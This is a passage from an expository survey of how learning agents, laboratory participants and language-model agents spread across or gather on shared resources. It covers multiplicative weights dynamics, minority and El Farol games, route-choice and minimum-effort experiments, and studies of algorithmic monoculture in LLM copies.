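The number *a* combines the step size with how steeply travel time rises with traffic. For two identical roads, it is twice the full-load travel time multiplied by ln(1/(1 − ε)). The drivers settle only if *a* is at most 2/[*b*(1 − *b*)], which is 8 for an even split. In the example, *a* is 6.3 for the 30-minute roads and 12.6 for the 60-minute roads. The limit of 8 corresponds to a full-load time of about 38 minutes.

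If *b* is one half, then above this limit drivers alternate between two splits. As *a* grows, the average cost approaches double the minimum. If the roads differ, so that *b* is not one half, a sufficiently large *a* always produces chaos. Chotibut and colleagues also proved that in all these cases, each road's average share of drivers over time equals its equilibrium share. Someone who looked only at average traffic over a month would therefore conclude that the drivers were in equilibrium.

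The average travel time on each 60-minute road is also 30 minutes, because the road is nearly empty every other day. A driver who always took the same road would save about 24 minutes a trip. The price of anarchy is 1 here, since the even split is both the equilibrium and the best pattern, but that figure does not apply to drivers who never reach equilibrium and have this much regret. Reducing the step size over time eventually helps, but Chotibut and colleagues show that a large population may first go through an arbitrarily long chaotic period, and that the chaos never ends if the population also keeps growing slowly.

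A small change to the rule removes the problem. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two factors that researchers often treat as interchangeable, (1 − ε)^cost and 1 − ε × cost. With 1 − ε × cost, agents who start by giving every option some probability reach a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game. Each agent may have its own fixed step size ε, provided the factor stays positive. The proof shows that the expected value of Rosenthal's potential, defined here using costs, falls every round until the agents' probabilities stop changing.

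With the first factor, learning can cycle even with two agents and two identical resources. In the paper's example, a resource costs 1/2 for a lone user and 1 each for two users, and the step size is about 0.99995. If both agents start with the same probability of picking resource 1, other than 50%, that probability almost always ends up alternating between about 14% and 86%. With the second factor and the same step size, it goes almost directly to 50%.

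In these results, whether learning converges or becomes chaotic depends on the step size relative to the costs. Kleinberg and colleagues assume small steps. Because 1 − ε × cost must stay positive, agents need smaller steps when costs are higher, so on the 60-minute roads ε would have to be below 1/60. Chotibut and colleagues fix the step size and increase the traffic until agents react too strongly to settle. In all three cases the agents update at the same time, so the guarantee that agents settle when they move one at a time does not apply.

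### Learning from one's own payoff

The drivers in these examples learn how long both roads took. In practice, agents often learn only the payoff of their own choice, which computer scientists call *bandit feedback*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Such an agent has to keep trying resources that look bad, because otherwise it would never notice if they improved.

Learning by playing is hard when an agent needs several resources at once, as a driver does when choosing a route made up of several roads, because the number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the number of roads. Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, found a rule that avoids trying every route. Each agent uses only its own choices and payoffs, and the number of rounds needed to come close to an equilibrium depends on the number of agents and resources,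 not on the number of routes. However, the rule does not protect an agent whose rivals use a different rule.

Panageas and colleagues provided that protection with a method in which an agent keeps a probability for each road instead of each route, and lowers it after the road proves slow. Every useful road keeps at least a small minimum probability, so the agent continues to sample all of them. The agent then uses these probabilities to choose randomly among a few complete routes. The method is no-regret whatever the others do, and if everyone uses it, play comes close to equilibrium in almost every round. Agents must learn the travel time on each road they used. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024) covers agents who learn only the total travel time of their route.

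These guarantees do not show that agents learn quickly. With *n* agents, *m* resources and a permitted error of ε, Panageas and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds is proportional to *n*^6.5 × *m*^7/ε^5. For six agents, two resources and an error of 0.1, this is more than a trillion rounds, even without the constant factor. The bound of Cui and colleagues is about a million times higher. Both bounds are for the worst case, and agents may learn much faster in an ordinary game.

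### Settling on the wrong resource

Cui and colleagues' game also allows payoffs to rise with the load. On these cooperative resources, agents reach an equilibrium easily, but it may not be the better one. Suppose a large population uses multiplicative weights with payoffs instead of costs. Each user of A gets a payoff equal to the share of agents on A, and each user of B gets 1.5 times the share on B. As in the six-agent game, the starting split determines the outcome. Everyone ends up on A if more than 60% start there, and on B if fewer do. A large step size causes cycles on competitive roads, but here it only makes the agents gather sooner. If they gather on A, each gets 1, when they could each get 1.5 on B.

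In Arthur's 1989 model, chance can decide the starting point. Half of the arriving agents prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If the preference is worth 3.5 to each agent and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff, all agents follow their own taste at first. A's lead over B then rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. Once A is four adopters ahead, every later agent chooses A, even those who prefer B. The same happens in reverse if B gets four ahead. Arthur called this *lock-in*. One technology gets four ahead after 16 arrivals on average, and each is equally likely to win.

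Agents who do not know the payoffs are even less likely to escape lock-in, because individual trials mislead them. If all six agents in the original example are on A, one who tries B alone gets 1.5 instead of 6 and will conclude that B is worse. It has learned what a lone user of B gets, but not that six users would get 9 each. On a competitive resource, by contrast, a lone visitor gets the highest payoff the resource can give.

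At least five of the six agents would have to try B in the same round for any of them to get more than 6. If each tries B independently 10% of the time, this happens about once in 18,000 rounds. If they become more confident in A and try B only 1% of the time, it happens about once in 1.7 billion rounds. Agents with permanently noisy estimates leave A much sooner. With an agreed timetable, like the one in a learning equilibrium, all six agents could try B in the same round and learn its value immediately. However, the proof by Ashlagi and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that costs never fall as the load rises.

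### El Farol and the minority game

Most of the learners above react directly to costs. In 1994 Arthur described people who instead try to forecast what the others will do. Every week, 100 people decide whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, which is enjoyable only if no more than 60 come. They know past attendance but cannot consult one another. A forecast that everyone believes will be wrong, because nobody comes if they all expect a crowd and everybody comes if they all expect a quiet night.

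Arthur gave each person several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week". Each person used whichever rule had recently been most accurate. In his simulations, attendance never stopped fluctuating, but its average stayed close to 60. The variety of rules kept the whole population from making the same mistake at once.

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the *minority game*, which researchers have since given to language models. In each round, an odd number of agents, *N*, each choose one of two sides, and those on the side with fewer agents win a point. All agents see which side won in each of the last *m* rounds, so there are 2^*m* possible histories. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for each history. Each agent receives a few tables at random, usually two, and in each round uses the one that would have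 won the most points so far.

For comparison, if all *N* agents chose sides by tossing coins, the variance of the number on one side would be *N*/4. A smaller variance means that the two sides are closer to equal and more agents win. When agents learn instead, the variance depends mainly on the ratio of possible histories to agents, 2^*m*/*N*.

| Rounds remembered | Possible histories | Ratio for 101 agents | Result |
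|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | worse than coin flips |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | close to the best, and better than coin flips |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | about the same as coin flips |

When the ratio is low, there are few substantially different tables, so many agents have similar ones. If side 0 wins after a given history, tables that recommended side 0 then gain a point and more agents use them. The next time that history occurs, side 0 is overcrowded and loses. Li and colleagues found that in this range, each side was equally likely to win after any given history, which left agents no pattern to exploit. The most successful agents were those whose two tables were most alike, because they could hardly switch and so could not follow the crowd.

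When the ratio is very high, agents' tables have little in common and their choices are almost independent. The best results come at an intermediate ratio of about 0.35, where agents' choices offset one another without communication.

Li and colleagues tested whether this depends on the payoff. In some games, winners got more when the minority was small, and in others when it was large. The balance between the two sides depended on the ratio in almost the same way each time, and was best at the same value. Even a payoff ten times higher for a minority of exactly 43 out of 101 made no noticeable difference. Agents would have to take turns losing to benefit from it, but they never discover how because they rank their tables by average past performance. When the payoff strongly favoured small minorities, agents earned the least on average at the ratio where the two sides were most evenly balanced.

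### More or fewer places than agents

In the minority game, slightly fewer than half the agents can win. *Phase Structure of Resource Allocation Games*, by Savit, Brueckner and colleagues, varies the supply. Each agent requests one unit from one of two suppliers, which have 100 units each. In the main version, a supplier's customers each get a point only if it has enough for all of them. With 201 agents, this is the minority game.

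With 203 agents who remembered six rounds, exactly one supplier was overloaded about 90% of the time, much as in the minority game. With 209 agents, both suppliers were overloaded in almost every round, so hardly anyone earned a point. Overloading both suppliers is a Nash equilibrium in this version, because when 105 agents use one supplier and 104 use the other, an agent who switches still gets nothing. But if nine agents had moved from the smaller group to the larger one, the remaining 95 would all have earned a point.

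Between these two cases, populations with the same settings could behave very differently. Savit and colleagues ran the game 32 times for each number of agents from 201 to 214, with a memory of eight rounds. For some of these numbers, some runs resembled the minority game while others got stuck with both suppliers overloaded, and none fell in between. The tables agents received at the start strongly affected which type of run occurred but did not always determine it. A similar split appeared when supply was plentiful, and also when overloaded suppliers shared out what they had. The split occurred only when there was at least about one possible history for every three agents. In this range, knowing the supply, the number of agents and their memory was not enough to predict how well the agents would do.

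With many resources, finding a free one is harder. The Kolkata restaurant problem has as many restaurants as customers, and a restaurant serves a customer only if nobody else comes. Customers who choose at random get served about 37% of the time. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) cites learning rules that raise this to 50–80%.

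In their own version of the El Farol model, visitors notice only some of the other guests, and those who stay at home learn nothing. People's records may therefore be misleading, since they cover only the nights they went out, which may have been quieter. The bar also learns how customers respond and adjusts its prices. A discount may fill the bar, the crowd may put people off, and the bar may then offer another discount. Prices could steady attendance as tolls improve traffic, but a bar that maximises profit may also charge too much and leave seats empty. Polenakis and colleagues do not prove that either side's learning settles, and they have not tested the model on data.

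### Staying while satisfied

Agents can spread out reasonably well without forecasts or probabilities. In *Self-organization of common good usage and an application to Internet services*, Pires, Mancuso and colleagues (2025) studied a rule that needs almost no information. Agents keep using a resource until it fails to serve them, then move to another at random. The paper applies this rule to mobile phones choosing which server should handle their requests. A request fails if the server has no room for it or answers too late, which happens more often when the server has more users.

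The split between servers stops changing when equal numbers of users leave each one. Suppose 90 users share two servers, and the chance of failure is the number of users divided by 360 on the large server and by 90 on the small one. With 60 users on the large server and 30 on the small one, ten users on each fail per round and switch servers. The small server has too many users, since its failure rate is about 33% and the large server's is about 17%. The overall rate is 22%, compared with 31% if the users split evenly and 20% if 72 used the large server and 18 the small one, which would give everyone the same chance of failure.

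Users can reach this better split by tolerating more failures on the large server. If they leave it only after four failures but leave the small one after the first, the flows balance with 72 users on the large server and 18 on the small one. In this example, only 60% of users need to be selective, because they can all stay on the large server while the rest divide evenly between the two.

Pires and colleagues also let users learn how patient to be from their own failures. In simulations with 1,000 users and three servers at three-quarters of full capacity, 2.65% of requests failed, within 4% of the theoretical figure for equal quality. The three servers' failure rates stayed close together even when the workload changed every hour, but remained clearly different when users had fixed patience. Small oscillations appeared at first, then faded. Under this rule, only users who have had failures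 move, and they move at different times, so the population does not swing between servers as the drivers on the 60-minute roads swing between routes.

### Faster and slower learners

When a self-interested user of these servers learns to avoid the worst one, the others benefit too. On transport networks, some people's learning can instead put others at a disadvantage. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 commuters who travel from two starting points to the same destination. Each commuter keeps an estimate of every route's cost and moves it part of the way towards the latest cost experienced. The commuter's learning rate sets how far the estimate moves. Commuters usually take the route with the lowest estimated cost but sometimes try another at random, which they do less often over time.

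One network is a version of Braess's paradox. In equilibrium, every commuter's travel time is 1.5 without a new link and 2 with it. When both groups learned at the same rate, their travel times ended up between these two figures, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned up to five times faster, it had shorter trips throughout, although the average over all commuters was about the same.

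Michailidis and colleagues use the learning rate to represent resources such as time, money and access to information. They cite evidence that people in poorer neighbourhoods explore less. But their simulations gave all commuters the same exploration schedule and varied only how fast they updated their estimates, so the results do not directly test the effect of exploring less.

The second network is a simplified Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling to the central station from the west and the east. In equilibrium, the North–South line, which opened in 2018, lowers the average cost from 48.5 to 36.7 and the gap between the two groups from 27 to about 14. A possible future line between West and Amstel would lower the average to 33.2 and the gap to less than 5. When commuters had to learn, they eventually reached the lowest total cost with the North–South line, but when those from the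 east learned faster, those from the west ended up with longer trips than in equilibrium. With both lines, the total cost stayed above the minimum even after 10,000 rounds for some combinations of learning rates, and in several cases the slower learners still had longer trips.

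## How well do people coordinate in experiments?

People may not follow any of these learning rules, so economists and psychologists have also run these games in the laboratory, usually for real money. The experimenter sets the payoffs and decides what each participant sees.

### Entering a market

In a market-entry experiment, staying out earns a fixed payoff, while entering earns less as more people enter. Participants cannot talk and all face the same choice, so they have no way to know who should enter. Yet the number of entrants is usually close to the equilibrium number, a result that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in 1988 looked like "magic".

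Later experiments confirmed the results for total entry, but found that individuals were not playing the equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998), Amnon Rapoport and co-authors varied the market's capacity over 100 rounds. Total entry stayed close to the equilibrium, whether staying out earned or lost money. But people differed a lot in how they decided, and these differences did not shrink with practice.

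In *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game*, Erev and Rapoport (1998) had groups of 12 play 20 rounds with a fixed capacity. The number of entrants quickly approached the equilibrium, as they had predicted from a simple model in which people repeat whatever has paid well. The approach was faster when people had more information. In *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2000) offered a choice of two markets, and total entry again matched the equilibrium well. Most people eventually entered whenever the markets' combined capacity was above a personal cutoff, then chose between the markets more or less at random, with odds that depended on the difference in capacity.

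Learning theory predicts that a group will eventually sort itself into people who always enter and people who always stay out. Duffy and Hopkins (2004) tested this in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* with nine groups of six people over 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. A lone entrant got $10.20, and each further entrant lowered the payoff from entering by $2. In the stable pattern where nobody randomises, two people enter and get $8.20 each, while four stay out. The table gives averages over all rounds.

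| What people saw after each round | Average number of entrants | Average payoff | Groups where the same two people entered in all of the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoff | 1.9 | $7.82 | 0 of 3 |
| Also how many had entered, and both payoffs | 2.2 | $7.60 | 0 of 3 |
| Also what each person had chosen | 2.2 | $7.75 | 2 of 3 |

People who saw only their own payoff did not know they were playing with others, yet about two of them entered in an average round. But in all nine groups, members earned less on average than the $8 each could have earned by never entering.

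Groups that learned only the totals earned the least. Groups that could also see each person's choices were much better at sorting themselves into people who entered and people who stayed out. In one of these groups, the same two people entered in each of the last 46 rounds. In another, two people did so in each of the last 15. The third kept to a stable pattern for only seven rounds. The learning models that Duffy and Hopkins tested do not predict this effect, because in those models only the number of entrants matters, not who they are. A plausible explanation is that people could see who was determined to enter and gave way to them.

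### Choosing between two roads

Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues (2002), in *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour*, had 12 groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds. Travel time was 6 plus twice the number of users on the main road, and 12 plus three times the number of users on the side road. The students knew only that the main road was faster if both had the same number of users. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 the side road, and each gets a payoff of 10. The best possible split, with 11 on the main road and 7 on the side road, raises the group's total payoff only from 180 to 181.

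The average number of drivers on the side road was 5.98 in the six groups where drivers learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they also learned the travel time on the other road. But the number never settled, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9 in every group, and four or five of the 18 drivers switched roads in a typical round.

For comparison, suppose each driver took the side road at random 32% of the time, which would make the two roads equally good on average. The standard deviation would then be just under 2, and the average payoff would be 8.8. The students averaged 9.1 or 9.2, only a little better than these random drivers.

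Learning the other road's travel time helped slightly. It lowered the average number of switches per round from 4.8 to 4.3 and raised the average payoff from 9.11 to 9.24. Selten and colleagues suggest that drivers who see only their own road sometimes take the other one just to check it.

In every group, people who switched roads more often tended to earn less. About 44% of the students tended to switch after a bad payoff. Another 14% tended to switch after a good one, apparently because they expected others to crowd onto the road where they had just done well. The rest showed no strong tendency either way. This mix of responses may have kept the swings small, as different forecasting rules did among Arthur's bar-goers.

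### A new link that slows everyone down

When the equilibrium is almost the best possible split, an experiment cannot show whether people are drawn to the equilibrium or to a good outcome. The two differ in Braess's paradox. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009), groups of 18 people chose routes for 40 rounds in a simple network and for 40 rounds in the same network with one more link.

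Without the link, there are two routes, each made up of a road that always costs 210 and a road that costs 10 times its number of users. With nine drivers on each route, everyone pays 300. The new link is free and connects the two variable-cost roads into a third route. A driver who takes this route replaces a road costing 210 with one costing at most 180, so it is the better choice whatever the others do. When all 18 drivers take it, each pays 180 on both roads, for a total of 360.

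*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses people's average route choices as a benchmark for language models. Without the link, an average of 9.02 people took one route and 8.98 the other. With it, 14.8 of the 18 took the new route, averaged over all rounds. Rapoport and colleagues found that people moved towards the new route with experience even though their earnings fell sharply, and that it made no difference which network they played first.

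*Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) repeated the test with ten groups of 18 in a network with four routes. In this network, two additional free links raise the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240. Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. In five groups, players learned how many people had used each route and what it had cost. In the other five, they learned this only for the route they had chosen.

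Without the links, the average loads were again close to equilibrium in both conditions. In the last ten rounds with the links, an average of 15.8 of the 18 people took the new routes when they had full information, and 14.9 did when they saw only their own information. The groups with less information were slower to move to the routes that made everyone worse off. They earned 11% more than the fully informed groups with the links and 3% more without them.

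Individuals differed as much as Selten's drivers did. In a typical group, one person kept the same route throughout each network, while four others switched almost every round.

In these experiments, feedback about the options people did not take changed payoffs only a little, and not always for the better. It can save drivers from having to check another road, but it can also lead them to a bad equilibrium sooner. In the market-entry experiment, being able to see what each person was doing mattered more than this feedback.

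### Foraging from two pools

*The Distribution of People to Resources in a Networked Multi-player Environment* (Goldstone and Ashpole, 2004) had people discover the resources themselves, whereas participants in the road experiments could read the payoffs off a screen. The experiment put 166 students, in eight groups of 12 to 28, into a shared virtual world. Pieces of food kept appearing in two pools, and a player collected a piece by being the first to reach it. Each piece was a ticket in a lottery for $10.

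Each group played six five-minute sessions, with the food divided between the pools 50/50, 65/35 or 80/20. In half the sessions, players saw all the food and all the other players. In the other half, they saw only themselves and the food they had just collected.

The groups spread out in roughly the right proportions within 40 seconds, even when players could see almost nothing. But too few players used the richer pool, an error called *undermatching*. Of the players who were at either pool, 60.6% were at the richer one when it had 65% of the food, and 73.5% when it had 80%. If the players at each pool collected all its food, each player at the 80% pool got about 44% more than each player at the 20% pool, so some players at the poorer pool would have gained by moving.

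Being able to see everything reduced the error only slightly, with the 80% pool attracting 74.8% of players when they could and 72.2% when they could not. Visibility had a bigger effect on stability. When players could not see one another, crowds moved back and forth between the pools about every 50 seconds. Goldstone and Ashpole suggest that players left a crowded pool without knowing that others were leaving too. Players who could see a crowd already heading for the other pool had a reason to stay.

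Roberts and Goldstone (2006), in *EPICURE*, simulated foragers who weigh distance, nearby food, crowding and their own past successes to explain undermatching. They argue that it occurs because foragers can be in only one place at a time, so individuals and groups sample too little of the space to learn how much the pools differ. They also argue that players did not block one another, since two could stand on the same square, and that poor visibility cannot be the main cause, since undermatching also occurred when everything was visible.

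A follow-up experiment by Goldstone, Ashpole and Roberts showed players only some of this information. When players could see the food but not their rivals, too many went to the richer pool, presumably because they couldn't see how many people were competing there. When they could see their rivals but not the food, they undermatched again, so they were not simply following the crowd.

Space cannot fully explain undermatching, however. Roberts and Goldstone cite experiments in which people chose one of two colours and shared the points assigned to it, and these groups also undermatched. Random mistakes would push any group in this direction, as noise does in the Huberman–Hogg model. But mistakes should also have put too many of Selten's drivers on the side road, and on average there were almost no excess drivers there. Why people undermatch in some settings and not in others remains unclear.

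### The weakest link

The best-known experiment with rising payoffs had a much worse result. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied the *minimum-effort game*, in which each person in a group chooses an effort from 1 to 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. A person's payoff in dollars is

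0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (the person's own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70. Everyone choosing the same number is always an equilibrium, because a person who goes higher pays for effort that achieves nothing, and one who goes lower saves 10 cents but loses 20 for each step down. The efforts resemble seven cooperative resources, except that a high effort pays well only if nobody chooses a lower one.

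Groups of 14 to 16 people played for ten rounds and saw the group's minimum effort after each. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% chose the lowest effort, 1. They evidently understood the game, because when Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, 96% chose the highest effort, 7, by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds.

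The collapse is understandable if people are even slightly unsure of one another. Suppose a person thinks that everyone else will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays $1.30 if all the others do the same and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose it is at least one half. With one partner, the person must think that partner is at least 50% likely to choose 7, but with 14 others who decide independently, the person must think each is more than 95% likely to do so.

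*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several experiments with groups of different sizes. The table gives the lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

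The pairs in the table played together in every round. When Van Huyck and colleagues instead gave each person a new partner every round, the effort people chose varied with no clear trend. People therefore seem to need both a small group and the chance to build on earlier success with the same partner to coordinate well.

### Getting large groups to the better equilibrium

Weber built larger groups from pairs because pairs coordinate well. In nine sessions, a pair played alone for five or six rounds. Ten others then joined, usually one at a time, after seeing the lowest effort in every earlier round. When the groups first reached 12 members, the lowest effort was 7 in three groups, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three. In five groups that started with 12 members, the lowest effort always fell to 1.

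Newcomers needed to know what had happened in the earlier rounds. In three further sessions where they had not seen those rounds, the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. Slow growth is still an unreliable remedy, and one group developed a custom of lowering its effort by one whenever somebody joined. With few sessions, the statistical evidence is also modest when each group counts as one observation.

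In the minimum-effort game, one person who breaks an agreement to move together spoils it for everyone. Weber notes that large groups find it hard to coordinate even when they can communicate. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports that in earlier experiments, communication and leadership helped very small groups but had mixed effects in somewhat larger ones. Lower effort costs or higher rewards improved results in groups of four, but did not bring them to the best equilibrium.

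Riedl and colleagues found that letting people choose their partners is a much stronger remedy. Their groups had 8 or 24 members and played for 30 rounds. In one version, everyone had to interact with everyone else. Groups of 8 sometimes coordinated well, but groups of 24 never did. In the other version, two people interacted only if both wanted to. Each person's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their partners and was proportional to the number of partners, so avoiding someone meant giving up some payoff.

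When people could choose their partners, groups of both sizes soon reached the best outcome, in which everyone chose an effort of 7 and interacted with everyone else. Average payoffs were 40 to 60% higher than without this choice. At first, people who chose high efforts excluded those who chose low ones, and the excluded people then raised their efforts to get back in. Free choice of partners adds a huge number of new equilibria, which would have suggested the opposite result.

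A related experiment, *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, let people leave their groups or merge them, and made larger groups more profitable. Most communities ended up with large groups that coordinated efficiently. Small groups with high effort and mutual trust formed first, and people who had doubted them gradually joined.

### Payoff shape or experimental design?

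People seem better at spreading out than at gathering in these experiments, but part of the difference may come from how success is measured. Researchers judge drivers by the average number on each road, so one driver's mistake can offset another's. They judge the minimum-effort game by the lowest effort, so one player's extra effort can't make up for another's lack of it. Given how much the numbers varied among Selten's drivers, the split would be exactly 12 and 6 in only about a quarter of the rounds.

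The games also differ in how many stable outcomes they have. Each road network has only one set of equilibrium loads, so any group that settles will reach those loads. The minimum-effort game has seven equilibria, and a group can settle in the wrong one. Payoffs that fall with crowding don't guarantee a good result either. In Braess's network, drivers followed their incentives to the more expensive route.

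Rising payoffs do not always cause a collapse either. In another experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Crawford also describes, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Groups of nine almost always settled within ten rounds at their first-round median. Group size does not explain the difference, because groups of eight or nine all fell to an effort of 1 when the minimum counted. One careless person can ruin everyone's payoff under the minimum rule but hardly affects the median. In the global-game experiment, where a risky option could succeed without everyone choosing it, many groups of 15 also succeeded.

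Few experiments change only whether crowding helps or hurts, and those that do study choices between a safe and an uncertain option, not loads over many rounds. In *“Betting on nature” or “betting on others”*, Chierchia, Nagel and Coricelli (2018) gave people the same possible earnings in games where they had to match others, in anti-coordination games, where they had to differ from others, and in lotteries. People avoided the uncertain option in the anti-coordination games as strongly as they avoided lotteries with unknown odds, and their choices in those games were uniquely unpredictable. Whether people have to match or differ therefore affects their choices even when the possible earnings are the same.

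The effect of knowing one's partner also depends on whether crowding hurts or helps. In *The differential impact of friendship on cooperative and competitive coordination*, Chierchia, Tufano and Coricelli (2020) found that playing with a friend rather than a stranger had different effects in an entry game, where two players who both enter get nothing, and a stag hunt, where a risky choice pays off only if the partner makes it too. *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination* reports a similar contrast for people who believed that their partner was like them. They took more risks in the stag hunt and fewer in the entry game than people who did not believe this. Thinking alike helps two people make the same choice, but in the entry game this means that both may enter.

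## Do AI agents spread out and gather as the payoffs require?

Copies of the same language model are an extreme case of agents that think alike. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers turn it into an agent by describing a situation to it and carrying out the choice it writes. If many firms build their agents on the same few models, agents that share a resource may reason in nearly the same way. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used the term *algorithmic monoculture* for cases where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm.

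### Copies that have to match or differ

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models with 301 people. There were 12 open questions, each asking for something like a city, a colour or a month. Under one rule, any valid answer would do. Under a second, the aim was to match an unseen partner's answer, and under a third, to differ from it. Each model answered each question 50 times under each rule. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed.

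| Rule | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models changed their answers when the rules changed. They answered with the number 1 about 6% of the time when any positive number would do, and 79% of the time when they had to match. They were better than people at matching and worse at differing. They also agreed much more often than people when they had no reason to.

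If two copies of a model answer independently, the probability that they agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer. A model that names Tokyo 90% of the time and Paris 10% of the time agrees with its copy 82% of the time, which helps when the goal is to match and hurts when it is to differ. A model that chose evenly among *n* answers would agree with any partner only 1/*n* of the time, or about 8% for months and 4% for letters of the alphabet.

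An agent can avoid making the same choice as its partner by randomising well or by being different from its partner. Pairing different models cut agreement from 27% to 8% without making any model better at randomising. People already have this advantage because they all differ from one another.

Agreement between copies varied widely by model. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time even when they had to differ, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11%. Without Gemma 3 27B, the average for copies would be about 23%, still far above the figure for people.

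The models seem to have understood the task. When they had to give different answers, their written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer, but a copy that reasons the same way is likely to find the same one.

Ballestero and colleagues also asked 14 of the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. When two copies both used this method, they agreed 12% of the time. When only one used it and the other just tried to differ, they agreed 4% of the time, the same rate as people. The models can therefore differ more often than they do unprompted, although their random picks are not evenly spread.

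Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, made copies agree less often under all three rules, so they did better when they had to differ and worse when they had to match. Even at the highest temperature, people were better than models at differing and worse at matching. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed the rate of agreement by only about two percentage points.

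When agents fail to make different choices, the loss can be small. In an example that Ballestero and colleagues adapt from earlier work, two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can focus on CVs or on letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different documents, 73% of each firm's new staff are highly productive, but the share falls to 69% if both read the same ones, because they then make the same mistakes.

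### Did player labels break the tie?

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found that some newer models do very well at anti-coordination. They tested 13 models in one-shot games against copies of themselves, without communication, and told each model that it was playing against itself. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the outcome of the worst equilibrium in which both copies use the same strategy.

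Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games. The two models that ran on their developers' servers, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven kinds of game, including anti-coordination.

Identical copies with identical instructions could not have achieved this. If each of two copies picks the first of two options with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. When the options are equally good, tossing a coin is both the best they can do and the equilibrium that scores 0. Different random seeds do not help, because *p* already includes all the chance in a copy's choice. More options do not help either, because an even mix is again both the best common strategy and the equilibrium.

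Something in the prompts must therefore have distinguished the copies, most likely a label. Sinishaw and colleagues describe querying the two copies "as Players 1 and 2", although they later attribute the poor scores to the lack of any player index to break the tie. With labels, both copies can reason that Player 1 should take the first option and Player 2 the second. The copies might also have used their positions in the payoff table. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the games without labels, so nobody knows how much of the success depended on them.

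Their results are therefore compatible with those of Ballestero and colleagues, whose models received no such clue. The hosted models were good at using their different roles to make different choices. The weaker models apparently had the same clue but did not use it.

The models had more trouble in larger groups. In one set of games, two teams of two or three agents each chose between two actions, and everyone's payoff fell as the combined load on a resource grew. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5 in these congestion games, while eight of the other nine open-weight models scored below 0. With three actions, even the top two models scored slightly below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues left the hosted models out of the team games because of cost.

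### Requests for a limited supply

Agents that play repeatedly can learn from past rounds, but they do not necessarily spread out. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a limited supply. As in the El Farol problem, agents that asked won a point if there was enough for all of them, and agents that held back won a point if there was not. Everyone else lost a point. The agents knew the number of players, the number of units available and how many agents had asked in recent rounds.

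With four agents and two units, demand exceeded supply in 72.5% of rounds when the agents used larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% when they used smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, demand would have exceeded supply in 31% of rounds.

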